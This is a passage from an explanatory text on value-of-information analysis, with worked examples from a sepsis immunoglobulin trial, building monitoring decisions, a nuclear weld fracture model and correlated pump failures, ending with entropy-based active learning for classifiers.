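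No trial of the proposed size in adults with sepsis appears to have taken place by late 2026. The literature search for the updated German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) found only two relevant new publications. The guideline still suggests not using IVIG and rates the evidence on mortality as very low quality, although a meta-analysis of 31 trials found fewer deaths with IVIG. *A Novel Scoring System* attributes a similar recommendation in international guidelines largely to biased trials that differed in patients, products and timing.

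Researchers planned at least one dosing trial, with 356 patients. *Adjunctive IgM-enriched immunoglobulin therapy with a personalised dose based on serum IgM-titres* (2021) describes the trial, which would compare a standard dose of immunoglobulin enriched with IgM, one class of antibody, with a dose adjusted to the patient's own IgM level. A copy of its registration, *Efficacy and Safety of Therapy With IgM-enriched Immunoglobulin With a Personalized Dose*, lists its status as unknown and its last update as May 2021.

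Large trials in this field are feasible. *Clinical efficacy of IgM-enriched immunoglobulin as adjunctive therapy* describes one with more than 3,000 newborns, in which standard immunoglobulin did not reduce deaths. New evidence for adults still comes from small studies. In *IgM- and IgA-Enriched Polyclonal Intravenous Immunoglobulin Therapy in Sepsis*, Yılmaz, Tulunay and Yılmaz (October 2026) still called the evidence conflicting. Their study was retrospective and included 50 patients treated between 2006 and 2010.

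### Delay, irreversible adoption and uptake

The ENBS formula assumes that results arrive immediately, that the health service can change its policy freely and that every doctor follows it. Relaxing these assumptions usually lowers the value of a trial.

The longer a trial takes, the fewer patients can benefit from its results. In the invented example, suppose the 50,000 patients arrive at 5,000 a year for ten years and the trial takes three years. Its results can then help only the 35,000 who arrive after it ends. With 310 patients per arm, the EVSI falls from £6.1 million to £4.3 million, which is less than the trial's cost of £4.5 million. No other sample size would have an EVSI above its cost either.

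Waiting can also mean withholding a treatment that is probably better. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a British feasibility study, therefore counts the delay in making and implementing recommendations as a cost of research. If the health service in the example withheld the treatment for three years, the expected loss would be £500 for each of 15,000 patients, or £7.5 million in total. The health service would do better to adopt the treatment at once and stop using it if the trial results were unfavourable.

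That plan works only if adoption is reversible. Once a treatment is in general use, doctors and patients may refuse to have it assigned at random, which would make a trial impossible. In that case, the health service has to choose between adopting the treatment now and waiting for evidence. If the expected gain is £500 per patient, adopting now is worth £25 million, while waiting three years for the trial is worth about £17 million after the trial's cost. If the expected gain is only £100, adopting now is worth £5 million and waiting is worth about £8 million.

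Sometimes a reversal is possible but expensive. Suppose dropping the treatment after three years would cost £7 million in retraining and contracts. The health service would drop it only if the expected loss from continuing was above £200 for each of the remaining 35,000 patients. This cost reduces the EVSI of the trial with 310 per arm from £123 to £79 per patient.

Doctors may also ignore the result. If only 60 per cent would stop using the treatment after a bad result, the trial's EVSI without any delay is £3.7 million, again less than its cost. A good result could also persuade more doctors to adopt the treatment. This benefit comes from changing behaviour rather than improving the decision, and a campaign based on existing evidence might achieve some of it more cheaply.

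The sepsis trial has a much larger margin. In the best-fitting model, if the results of the trial with 1,900 patients per arm arrive after five of the ten years, the ENBS falls from £137 million to about £52 million. If only half of doctors then follow the results, it falls further, to about £16 million. Delay could be far more expensive in the simple random-effects model, where IVIG has an average gain of £2,740. Each year without IVIG would cost patients and the NHS about £91 million in expected net benefit, several times the price of the trial.

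### Guidance and practice

An international task force of health economists has published guidance on these calculations. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) is for people who decide whether to adopt treatments or fund research. Its starting point is that a poor choice of treatment under a fixed budget worsens health elsewhere in the system. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) helps analysts choose a method for calculating the EVPPI and EVSI based on the features of the decision.

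Several British teams have used small trials to plan larger ones in this way. *Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* calculates that the best size for a full trial comparing pharmacist prescribing of pain medicines with usual treatment is 780 patients per arm at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY and 690 at £30,000. The urodynamics team doubled its result to cover both arms, then increased it to allow for patients who would not return their questionnaires, since the formula counts only complete data.

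The sepsis commission shows that a public funder may ask for the value of a trial before deciding whether to pay for it. It is weaker evidence that the figures determine funders' decisions, because the analysts advised against the trial for reasons outside the calculation. A funder that looked only at the ENBS would have found that it favoured starting the trial by at least £137 million, but this figure made no allowance for testing the wrong dose.

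## Monitoring buildings: comparing the value of a measurement with its price

The calculation used for the proposed sepsis trial, which would have cost about £20 million, also applies to a meter that costs £70 a year. In *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems*, Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) apply it to three decisions: how often to service heat pumps, how strongly to ventilate an office, and how deep to drill for a heating system that draws heat from the ground. They conclude that measurement is worth its price in all three. However, the buildings are simulated, and for two of the decisions they calculate only the value of a perfect measurement, so the margin between value and price matters as much as the conclusion.

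### A meter for thirty heat pumps

A research building at the University of Cambridge has 30 heat pumps that take heat from the outdoor air. They lose efficiency with use, and servicing restores some of it. The manager can choose up to 12 services a year, each covering all 30 pumps and costing £18,000. The manager does not know how efficient the pumps were when new, how far they have degraded or how much a service helps. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a smart electricity meter would reduce it. The uncertainty about next year's heating demand and electricity price is aleatoric, since no meter can measure them in advance.

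Without a meter, the best choice is two services a year, with an expected total cost of £1,876,300. With perfect information, the expected cost would be £1,874,640, so the EVPI is £1,660 a year. Langtry and colleagues subtract the £70 for the meter and report a net benefit of £1,590. This overstates the meter's benefit, because the EVPI includes the value of foreseeing demand and prices, and because a real meter gives imperfect estimates. But the meter would cover its price if it provided only 4 per cent of the EVPI. *Rationalising data collection for building energy systems using Value of Information Analysis* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, priced metering at £600 a year and also concluded that it was worthwhile. At that price the meter would have to provide 36 per cent of the EVPI, which is harder to assume.

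The annual cost could be between £1 million and £4 million. Perfect information would greatly improve the forecast, but it is worth less than 0.1 per cent of the expected cost because the options differ little in expected cost. By the study's formulas, the expected cost is about £1.888 million with no services, £1.879 million with one, £1.876 million with two and £1.882 million with three. Poor efficiency makes the cost much higher whichever option the manager chooses.

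### Ventilating an office

The second decision is how strongly to ventilate an office of 1,000 square metres that holds up to 100 people. The manager can replace the air 1, 3, 6, 12 or 20 times an hour. Stronger ventilation uses more electricity but prevents more infections, each of which costs the tenant three days of sick leave at £128 a day. About 2.2 per cent of the people who come in are already infected.

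The number of people who will come in is unknown, and the model treats every number from 0 to 100 as equally likely. For a manager who fixes the setting in advance, occupancy is a matter of chance. A sensor linked to the controls would count people before the system chooses a setting, so occupancy could be learned in time. Who then falls ill is still random, and the model averages over it.

Fans cost £6.88 a day for each hourly air change. The infection model is complicated, but a simple formula fitted to the published results reproduces them closely. With n people and a air changes an hour, the expected cost of illness in pounds a day is about

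0.215 × n² ÷ (a + 1).

The square reflects the fact that a fuller office has both more people to spread the virus and more people to catch it. Averaged over all occupancies, the daily costs are:

| Air changes an hour | Fans | Illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £7 | £360 | £367 |
| 3 | £21 | £180 | £201 |
| 6 | £41 | £103 | £144 |
| 12 | £83 | £55 | £138 |
| 20 | £138 | £34 | £172 |

A manager without a sensor should choose a setting of 12. With an exact count, the system would use the lowest setting for up to 16 people, 3 for up to 29, 6 for up to 53, 12 for up to 93, and 20 above that. The average cost falls to £117, so an exact count is worth £21 a day.

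Langtry and colleagues suggest that a desk-booking system might be a better buy than exact monitoring. Suppose the system reports only "quiet" (50 people or fewer) or "busy", and is wrong on one day in ten. Calculating its value takes five steps.

1. **Prior.** The chance of a quiet day is 0.505. The average of n² is 842 on quiet days and 5,909 on busy ones.
2. **Possible readings.** The system reports "quiet" with probability 0.505 × 0.9 + 0.495 × 0.1 = 0.504.
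3. **Posterior.** After that report, the chance that the day really is quiet is 0.454 ÷ 0.504 = 0.902. The average of n² is then about 1,339.
4. **Updated choice.** After "quiet", the expected cost is £93 at 3 air changes, £82 at 6 and £105 at 12, so the manager should switch to 6 and save £22. After "busy", 12 is still best.
5. **Average gain.** The saving comes on about half of all days, and 0.504 × £22.31 is about £11 a day.

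This £11 is the system's EVSI, which Langtry and colleagues call the expected value of imperfect information. It falls quickly as the error rate rises:

| Share of days with a wrong report | Value per day |
|---|---|
| 0% | £15.50 |
| 10% | £11.20 |
| 20% | £7.70 |
| 30% | £4.10 |
| 40% | £0.50 |
| 50% | £0 |

A rough report that is never wrong is worth about three quarters as much as an exact count. Errors reduce this value, partly because they make the manager more cautious. If a "quiet" report were fully reliable, the best setting after it would be 3. Above an error rate of about 41 per cent, the manager should ignore the reports and leave the setting at 12, even though they still carry some information about occupancy.

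In a year of 250 working days, the exact count is worth about £5,200 and the desk-booking system with 10 per cent errors is worth about £2,800. Exact monitoring is the better buy only if it costs less than about £2,400 a year more than the booking system. Langtry and colleagues quote sensor prices of $0.20 to $3 per square metre, or up to $3,000 for this office, but they do not give a price for the complete system, including controls and upkeep.

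They also state that monitoring could save up to £850,000 over 20 years. That is roughly the total cost that would remain with monitoring, at £117 a day for 7,300 days. Saving £21 a day over the same period comes to about £153,000, or £105,000 if the office opens 250 days a year. A buyer who took £850,000 as the upper limit could pay several times what the data were worth.

### The lead of the best option

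Langtry and colleagues repeat the calculation for other infection rates. The table takes the best settings and the values of an exact count from their work. The other two columns come from the fitted formula, with the desk-booking system again assumed to be wrong on one day in ten.

| Infection rate | Best fixed setting | Lead over next best setting | Value of exact count | Value of rough report |
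|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | £3 | £8 | £3.90 |
| 1% | 6 | £15 | £11 | £3.30 |
| 2% | 12 | £2 | £22 | £12.00 |
| 3% | 12 | £24 | £21 | £7.60 |
| 4% | 12 | £16 | £24 | £6.90 |
| 5% | 12 | £7 | £30 | £11.30 |

Between 2 and 3 per cent, the cost of illness at any given setting rises by half, yet the rough report loses more than a third of its value because the best setting's lead grows from £2 to £24 a day. The exact count loses almost none of its value, since it still identifies the individual days on which another setting is clearly better. The value of a measurement therefore depends much more on the decision being close when the instrument is poor.

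### Testing the ground before drilling

The third decision is the design of a ground-source heat pump for a block of ten flats. The designer chooses a length between 110 and 190 metres for each of 12 boreholes, at £70 a metre. If the boreholes are too short, the flats need expensive backup heating, and if they are too long, the extra drilling is wasted. The unknown is the ground's thermal conductivity, whose prior has a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.31 watts per metre per degree. Future weather, demand and prices would also vary, but the model holds them fixed.

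Without a test, the best length is 155 metres, at a lifetime cost of £819,100. Langtry and colleagues compare four tests and find that each is worth more than it costs. A thermal response test, which measures how the ground around a trial borehole responds to heating, has the highest net benefit, £19,000. Since it costs £5,000, its EVSI is about £24,000.

Assuming that the loss from a wrong length grows with the square of the error in conductivity gives approximate values for the other tests, because a test's value is then proportional to the share of the prior variance it removes. The study takes each test's quoted error as two standard deviations, so the thermal response test has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, or 0.097. It removes 0.31² ÷ (0.31² + 0.097²) = 91 per cent of the variance.

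| Test | Quoted error | Price | Approximate value | Approximate net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on site | 25% | £187 | £16,300 | £16,200 |
| Probe in a laboratory | 17% | £1,800 | £20,500 | £18,700 |
| Thermal response test | 10% | £5,000 | £24,000 | £19,000 |
| Extended response test | 5% | £10,000 | £25,700 | £15,700 |

Perfect knowledge would be worth about £26,300 under this approximation. Halving the error of the thermal response test adds about £1,700 to its value but £5,000 to its price, so the most precise test is not the best choice. The laboratory probe is nearly as good a choice as the thermal response test, and a small change in either price could make the probe the better choice.

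Whether a measurement is worth its price depends far more on the prior. In an earlier paper, *Value of Information Analysis for rationalising information gathering in building energy analysis* (2023), Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of only 0.12, with nine boreholes. Perfect knowledge was then worth £4,200, less than the £5,000 price of a thermal response test, so they advised against the test. By the same approximation, the real test would be worth only about £2,500, and the on-site probe about £800, still more than its £187 price.

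### Using one measurement more than once

A measurement is easier to justify when it informs several decisions. The EVPI for the 30 heat pumps is about £55 a year per machine. The 2023 paper by Langtry and colleagues models four heat pumps, with only their degradation unknown, and finds an EVPI of £220 a year, also £55 each. At that rate, a perfect £70 meter would have to serve at least two pumps to be worth its price, and a £600 system at least eleven.

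The number of buildings also matters for the ground test. Suppose that a developer plans several identical blocks on the same ground, and that the narrower prior of 2023 is right. The test costs £5,000 and is worth just under that for two blocks, so the developer needs at least three to justify it. Perfect knowledge would be worth £8,400 for two blocks, so a developer who compared that figure with the test's price would wrongly conclude that two were enough.

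Data also differ in how long they stay useful. The conductivity of the ground will be much the same for the next building, whereas yesterday's head count is of little use for setting today's ventilation. An occupancy sensor is valuable because it provides a new reading each day, and its price includes upkeep for as long as it runs.

Monitoring is worth less per building when several buildings share a single design decision. Langtry and Choudhary (2024), in *Quantifying the benefit of load uncertainty reduction*, consider a designer sizing solar panels, batteries and a grid connection. Monitoring electricity use before making the decision is worth £99,000 for one building and £284,000 for a district of five, or £57,000 per building. High demand in one building tends to offset low demand in another, so the designer already knows the district's total demand more precisely, in percentage terms,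 than any single building's.

### When waiting costs more than the data are worth

In the district of five buildings, a year of monitoring would reveal each building's pattern of use and estimate its mean and peak demand, with standard errors of 10 and 7.5 per cent. Variation from one year to the next would remain random. The readings would change the best equipment sizes by up to about 20 per cent in either direction, but the £284,000 saved is only 1.27 per cent of the expected cost over 20 years. Costs change fairly little around the best design, because a larger system costs more to build but saves more electricity.

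The main expense of monitoring is the delay, since the batteries need the meters anyway. Each year without the new system costs the district £717,000, so a five-month wait would cost as much as the data are worth. For a single building, a year's delay costs £145,000, which is also more than the value of monitoring it. If roof space limits how much solar power the district can install, the data are worth only £13,000, because the designer should fill the roofs with panels whatever the readings are.

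Learning only the mean demand is worth £156,000, but for existing buildings monthly bills already provide a good estimate of it. Learning only the peak is worth £30,000. The estimate for the pattern of use was −£141,000, which Langtry and Choudhary attribute to numerical error and count as zero. An error that large makes the comparison between these features uncertain, but it does not change the main conclusion, because even adding £141,000 to the £284,000 would give a total well below the cost of a year's delay.

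Better information can be worth much more when the design can still be changed. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (Langtry and Choudhary, 2025) models a site near Rotterdam that combines wind, solar power and storage. If the developer can resize the equipment after learning more about the efficiency, lifetime and price of storage, total costs fall by 18 per cent on average. Being able to switch to another storage technology saves a further 13 per cent, which is more than it costs to keep that option. If the park uses two storage technologies together, however, the option to switch costs more than it saves.

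### What would raise or lower the values

The assumed priors could change the results most. Attendance is unusually unpredictable in an office where any number of people from 0 to 100 is equally likely to come in. If between 40 and 80 people always came in, the fitted formula would put the value of an exact count at under £4 a day, or about £900 a year, instead of £21 a day.

Other simplifications matter less. The ventilation model leaves out the cost of heating or cooling the incoming air. If including it doubled the cost of each air change, the best fixed setting would fall from 12 to 6, but the value of an exact count would rise only to about £23. For offices with 5 to 25 square metres per person, the value ranges from £14 to £21.

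All the values for the 2024 decisions assume a risk-neutral manager. Monitoring could be worth more to someone who has to borrow against an uncertain budget. In the district simulations, the lifetime cost of the design chosen without monitoring ranged from £16.6 million to £28.6 million, and monitoring would narrow that range considerably. A lender might then offer better terms, a benefit that the £284,000 does not include.

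Data with several uses are also worth more than these figures suggest. The heat pump meter might help to prevent breakdowns or make the machines last longer, and Langtry and colleagues warn that leaving out such uses leads managers to collect too little data. The gains from separate decisions add up, while the manager pays for the meter only once. The meter is probably worth its price at £70 a year even without these other uses, and preventing one breakdown could make it worthwhile at £600.

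## A reactor safety model: does it matter which kind an uncertainty is called?

In the office ventilation example, attendance was a matter of chance for a manager who fixed the setting in advance, but a manager with a sensor could learn it in time. The same unknown can therefore have either label, and an analyst has to choose one before calculating the expected value of the perfect model (EVPM). Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested how much this choice affects the results of a nuclear safety model in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*. They wanted to check a view they had met among risk analysts, that an unclear label is harmless as long as it doesn't change the lessons of a study.

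### A weld after sixty years

The US Department of Energy funded the work through a programme to keep existing reactors running longer. Older risk assessments start from the chance that a component will fail, and their epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that chance. The newer models simulate the component's physics. Almost all their inputs are fixed quantities that nobody knows exactly, so it is harder to decide which to treat as random.

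The model describes a weld in the pipe that leads to the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of a reactor's cooling water. Hot water and stress can crack the weld from the inside, and a rupture would drain coolant from the reactor. The model calculates the pressure at which the weld would burst after 60 years, in three steps:

1. **Start of the crack.** The probability that a crack has started by time t is F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t ÷ η)^γ). The exponent γ (gamma) controls how closely the starting times cluster around the typical time η (eta), which falls steeply as stress rises. At the central value of the inputs, doubling the stress makes η 128 times shorter.
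2. **Growth.** The crack deepens at a rate that depends on temperature and on the stress at its tip, raised to a power β (beta) of about 1.6.
3. **Rupture.** The bursting pressure depends on the size of the crack and on the flow stress, a measure of the metal's strength. If the crack has gone right through the wall, the bursting pressure is zero.

The most influential inputs are the flow stress and the residual stress, which remains in the metal after welding. The residual stress has a mean of 330 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 110 MPa. For inputs with little published information about their uncertainty, including the flow stress, Unwin and colleagues assumed a range of 10 per cent either side of the usual value.

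### Eight classifications of the same inputs

| Case | Epistemic inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | All the main inputs |
| 3 | Residual stress and flow stress |
| 4 | Residual stress, flow stress, γ and β |
| 5 | γ and β |
| 6 | Residual stress |
| 7 | Flow stress |
| 8 | The parameters of the distributions for residual stress and flow stress |

The first seven cases keep each input's probability distribution the same and change only whether its uncertainty is labelled epistemic or aleatoric. Case 8 treats the two stresses as random but adds uncertainty about the distributions they come from. Even in case 2, the time a crack starts and its position around the pipe remain random.

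For each case, Unwin and colleagues drew 3,000 sets of epistemic values in an outer loop and, for each set, 3,000 sets of aleatoric values in an inner loop, which gave nine million bursting pressures. When they pooled these, labelling an input epistemic or aleatoric made almost no difference, as one would expect, because moving an input from one loop to the other does not change its distribution. A crack started within 60 years in 96.2 or 96.3 per cent of the runs in each of the first seven cases, and about 17 per cent of the bursting pressures were zero.

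The results diverged when the researchers averaged the bursting pressure over the inner loop and looked at how that average varied across the outer loop. The cases fell into two groups, depending largely on whether the residual stress was classed as epistemic. A cautious engineer might rely on the value that this average has a 95 per cent probability of exceeding. That value differed by more than 30 MPa between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 MPa.

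Unwin and colleagues also tried low percentiles in place of averages. They could not usefully compare the 5th percentiles because so many welds had a bursting pressure of zero. The 25th percentiles agreed somewhat better than the averages, but not well enough to call the result robust.

They concluded that advice from such models is generally unlikely to stay the same when the uncertainties are relabelled. In their view, anyone who believes the two kinds of uncertainty really differ needs a consistent and defensible way to sort the inputs. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2013) repeated this conclusion in *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*. The 30 MPa figure is not reliable for real reactors because it comes from one simplified weld and several assumed ranges, but the cause of the disagreement is general.

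Later, in slides from 2019, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly recommended, but did not require, that companies submitting this type of analysis give a basis for classifying inputs as epistemic or aleatoric. The NRC's 2022 *Technical Basis for the use of Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics in Regulatory Applications* says only that separating the two kinds may be useful in many analyses.

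### What the label changes in a decision

Unwin and colleagues did not attach costs to the weld, so their study has no EVPM. An invented decision shows how the label would affect one. Suppose that keeping an old weld is worth $10 million more on average than replacing it. Uncertainty about the residual stress gives this advantage a standard deviation of $20 million, and uncertainty about the flow stress adds an independent one of $10 million. Both effects are normal and add together. The formula from the Danube example then gives the EVPM, in millions of dollars:

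| Epistemic inputs | Expected advantage of keeping the weld | Average advantage with 95% confidence | EVPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Flow stress | 10 | −6.4 | 0.8 |
| Residual stress | 10 | −22.9 | 4.0 |
| Both | 10 | −26.8 | 4.8 |

An owner who maximizes expected utility keeps the weld in every row. An owner who requires 95 per cent confidence that the average advantage is positive keeps it in the first row and replaces it in the other three, although the weld is the same in all four. The maximum value of an inspection also depends on the row.

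The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of American guidance on earthquake hazards, describes the same problem. One model might place earthquakes at random across a region, while another includes an unknown number of faults in unknown places. Since geologists know little about those faults, both models give about the same average hazard. The second has far more epistemic uncertainty, so its percentile curves are very different, and a decision based on them depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model. Reports that separate the two kinds of uncertainty can also confuse readers. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) uses simple examples to show how people may misread the confidence bounds from two nested loops.

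However, the average hazard is not always enough to make a decision. Suppose that strengthening a building costs $2 million during construction and $10 million afterwards, and that the regulator will require it if the estimated hazard rises above a limit. The present estimate is just below the limit. If there is a 30 per cent chance that new research will raise the estimate above the limit, waiting costs $3 million on average, so the owner should strengthen the building now. If no research is likely to change the estimate, the owner can leave the building as it is. The National Academies panel therefore advises considering how much of the total uncertainty future knowledge might explain, regardless of how that uncertainty is labelled today.

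### Whether chance is in the world or in the model

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model might reduce it, and aleatoric otherwise. On this definition, the label can change when somebody invents a new instrument. In *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, Agrell, Dahl and Hafver (2021) likewise argue that the label has to depend on the modelling context. Even uncertainty about a coin toss is epistemic for someone who imagines a physical model that could predict the result from the starting conditions.

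Cracks in welds are another example. The NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides, says that crack growth depends on local conditions such as the metal's copper content and the shape of a flaw. For a weld picked at random, those conditions have a statistical distribution, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. For one particular weld, they are facts that somebody could in principle find out, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Both models are valid because they are used for different questions.

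A more sceptical view is that most of what people call randomness is ignorance that isn't worth removing. Unwin and colleagues come close to this view when they write that, outside quantum physics, irreducibility is more a matter of practicality than of principle. Suppose an engineer could predict when a weld will crack only by cutting it out and examining it. That would destroy the weld, so its owner might as well treat the date of the crack as random. On this view, we use the value of information to decide which unknowns are worth investigating, then call those epistemic and the rest aleatoric.

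Others hold that some chance belongs to the world itself. On standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, no measurement could reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to engineering in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treating aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the structure, arising from natural variation in materials and loads, and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. In their view, no amount of data reduces aleatoric uncertainty, and mixing the two kinds can bias an analysis.

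These views suggest different ways of setting up the calculation. If the labels depend on the modeller, the analyst has to sort the unknowns again for each decision and each new instrument. After this sorting, Agrell and colleagues let new data update only the epistemic part of the model, as the trial toss updated beliefs about the coin's bias. For the sceptic, the EVPM can change, and the only fixed upper limit is the EVPI, which includes the value of predicting everything. Someone who believes that chance exists in the world would treat the EVPM as a lasting limit on what research can achieve.

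For a decision that must be made now, all three approaches can give the same average. Li and colleagues give an example in which a structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. With normal distributions, the probability of failure is 0.0027. If the mean strength is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5, the probability rises to about 0.0058. Leaving out this uncertainty would underestimate the probability by about half, but including it gives the same result whether it is called epistemic or aleatoric. The National Academies panel agrees that calculating the average doesn't require labeling each component, provided that all the uncertainty is included.

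Under all three views, the analyst also values a study by averaging over whatever no available study can reveal before the decision. The views are more likely to conflict over research whose benefits are far off. A funder who thinks the timing of earthquakes is inherently random has no reason to pay for attempts to predict it, whereas a sceptic would ask how much the attempts might cost and how likely they are to succeed. Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when a new source of data could explain errors they had counted as noise.

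### Two pumps that nobody has tested

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think another effect of the label matters more. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and an analyst who mislabels it may miss that dependence.

Suppose that a reactor has two backup pumps of the same new design. If the design is sound, each pump fails when needed with a chance of 0.01, and if the design has a flaw, the chance is 0.19. Engineers consider the two cases equally likely, so the average chance is 0.1. An analyst who treats 0.1 as a known chance for each pump will multiply the two and conclude that both fail with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But either both pumps have the flaw or neither does, so the right figure is

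0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² = 0.0181.

In general, with p for the unknown chance of failure,

E[ p² ] = E[ p ]² + Var( p ).

The variance here is 0.09² = 0.0081, which is exactly what the first analyst left out. Neither pump physically affects the other, but the failure of one is evidence of a flaw. It raises the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.95, and therefore the second pump's probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.181.

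NRC guidance calls this a "state-of-knowledge correlation". It differs from a common-cause failure, such as a flood that disables both pumps at once, and a risk model needs to account for both effects. In an example with two valves, ignoring the correlation understates the average chance of a joint failure by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50. To include the correlation, a simulation draws one failure chance in each run and uses it for every component that shares the same data.

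The error grows with the number of components. With three of the pumps, the first analyst would put the chance that all fail at 0.001, when it should be 0.0034. The error can also remove an accident from the model, because analysts often drop sequences below a certain frequency to save computing time. If there are two pumps and an emergency that needs them occurs 8 times in 100 million years, the first analyst puts the frequency of an accident at 0.8 in a billion years. With a cut-off of one in a billion years, the program deletes the sequence, even though its correct frequency is 1.4 in a billion years.

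To see what testing the pumps is worth, suppose that the plant will need them once and that a failure of both would cost $100 million. The owner can install a third pump of another design for $1.5 million, which for simplicity never fails. There are three ways to model the two existing pumps:

| Assumption about the failure chances | Chance that both fail | Best choice now | Value of learning the chances |
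|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1 for each pump | 0.01 | No third pump | $0 |
| Unknown, and separate for each pump | 0.01 | No third pump | $528,000 |
| Unknown, and the same for both pumps | 0.0181 | Third pump | $745,000 |

Under the first assumption, the expected loss is $1 million, so the third pump looks too expensive. Testing also looks pointless, since there is nothing to learn. If instead either all the pumps have a design flaw or none do, the expected loss is $1.81 million, and the owner should buy the third pump unless tests show that the design is sound.

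Under the last assumption, ten test starts would be worth about $546,000. If none fails, the expected loss falls to $0.44 million and the owner can do without the third pump, but even one failure would justify buying it. Two starts would be worth only $38,000. One would be worth nothing, because the expected loss would still be $1.63 million after a success, so the owner would buy the pump whatever the result.

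The middle row applies when each pump's chance of failure is independently 0.01 or 0.19, perhaps because flaws arise when individual pumps are assembled. This case may help to explain an old disagreement about whether to treat components as correlated because their failure rates come from the same distribution. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that doing so is overly conservative and that assuming no correlation is more realistic. That would be right if the distribution mostly described real differences between pumps, but if it mostly described ignorance about one rate shared by all the pumps, assuming no correlation would make the plant look too safe. Records of individual pumps could help to distinguish the two cases.

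The first analyst's mistake was to replace an unknown number with its average before working out what depends on it. Calling the uncertainty "aleatoric" would not by itself have caused this. Someone could describe the flaw as a random event in the designer's office, draw it once for both pumps and get 0.0181, and testing would still be valuable.

### Sorting the unknowns or pricing the studies

Calculating the EVPM may appear circular. The analyst has to separate what research could reveal from what it could not, but the purpose of the exercise seems to be to find out what research can achieve.

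Whether a study could reveal a quantity is a question about instruments, separate from whether the knowledge would be worth having, which depends on the options and their consequences. An engineer may know that an ultrasound scan would find a deep crack without knowing whether any result would change the maintenance plan. This distinction partly answers the charge of circularity, because the reasoning is circular only if "reducible" means "worth reducing", as the sceptical view tends to assume.

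The analyst doesn't need to sort the uncertainties into epistemic and aleatoric. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) depends on the joint probability distribution of the unknowns and on how likely each study result is given their values, but not on how they are labelled. The value of the ten test starts came from this kind of calculation. An analyst can repeat it for every feasible study, subtract each study's cost and choose the study with the highest net value.

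The analyst still has to judge which unknown quantities to include in the model, because data have value only if they can inform one of them. Under the first assumption about the pumps, the model contains no quantity that test starts could inform, so even a million of them would have an EVSI of zero. Judging what to include replaces judging how to label the uncertainty, and it is easier to check. One could ask the analyst what chance of failure they would give the next start if nine out of ten test starts had failed. If the answer is anything other than 0.1, a model built on the first assumption has left out an epistemic quantity.

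Valuing every study separately also takes time, and the list may omit studies that nobody has designed yet. The EVPM remains useful as a quick upper bound. If it is unclear whether a quantity is epistemic or aleatoric, the analyst can count it as epistemic, which can raise the EVPM but never lower it. For the weld with an expected advantage of $10 million, the bound is $4.8 million if both stresses are epistemic, so the owner can reject a $6 million inspection without deciding which kind of uncertainty each stress has. For a $2 million inspection, the owner needs to know what it measures, because it could be worth up to $4 million if it measures the residual stress but at most $0.8 million if it measures only the flow stress.

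## Choosing training data for a machine-learning model

Someone building an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into classes, usually has far more pictures than labels, because a person must label each picture by hand. In active learning, the builder uses the current model to choose which pictures to label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes the goal as the best model with the least possible data. Each label is a small study that costs money, so the builder could rank pictures by the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Researchers more often rank them by epistemic uncertainty, measured in bits, which they calculate without considering any decision.

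### Splitting entropy

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If the model's parameters θ are uncertain, the entropy of its prediction y has two parts:

H[ y ] = E[ H[ y | θ ] ] + I(y; θ).

The middle term, usually called aleatoric uncertainty, is the expected entropy that would remain if the parameters were known. The last term, usually called epistemic uncertainty, is the expected information gain. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is standard in active learning, in deciding when a model should decline to answer, and in detecting inputs unlike the training data. The information gain is also called the BALD score, after Houlsby and colleagues' method,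 "Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement". The score is high when different plausible parameters give confident but conflicting predictions.

For the coin with a bias of 0.8 or 0.3, the split is

0.993 = 0.802 + 0.191 bits.

About 19 per cent of the entropy is epistemic, compared with 25 per cent of the variance and 44 per cent of the bettor's expected value of perfect information.

The 0.191 bits is also the average amount by which a trial toss reduces the bettor's uncertainty about the coin's bias. Before the toss, the bettor has one bit of uncertainty about which coin is being used. Heads reduces this to 0.845 bits and tails to 0.764. Because the two calculations give the same result, Houlsby and colleagues could save computation by working with the current model's predictions instead of its parameters. This avoids a separate Bayesian update for every possible label of every candidate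 picture.

For a neural network, builders often use an ensemble, which is several copies of the model trained from different random starting points. They treat each copy as one possible value of θ. The information gain is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the copies' predictions.

### Labels for noise and labels that change nothing

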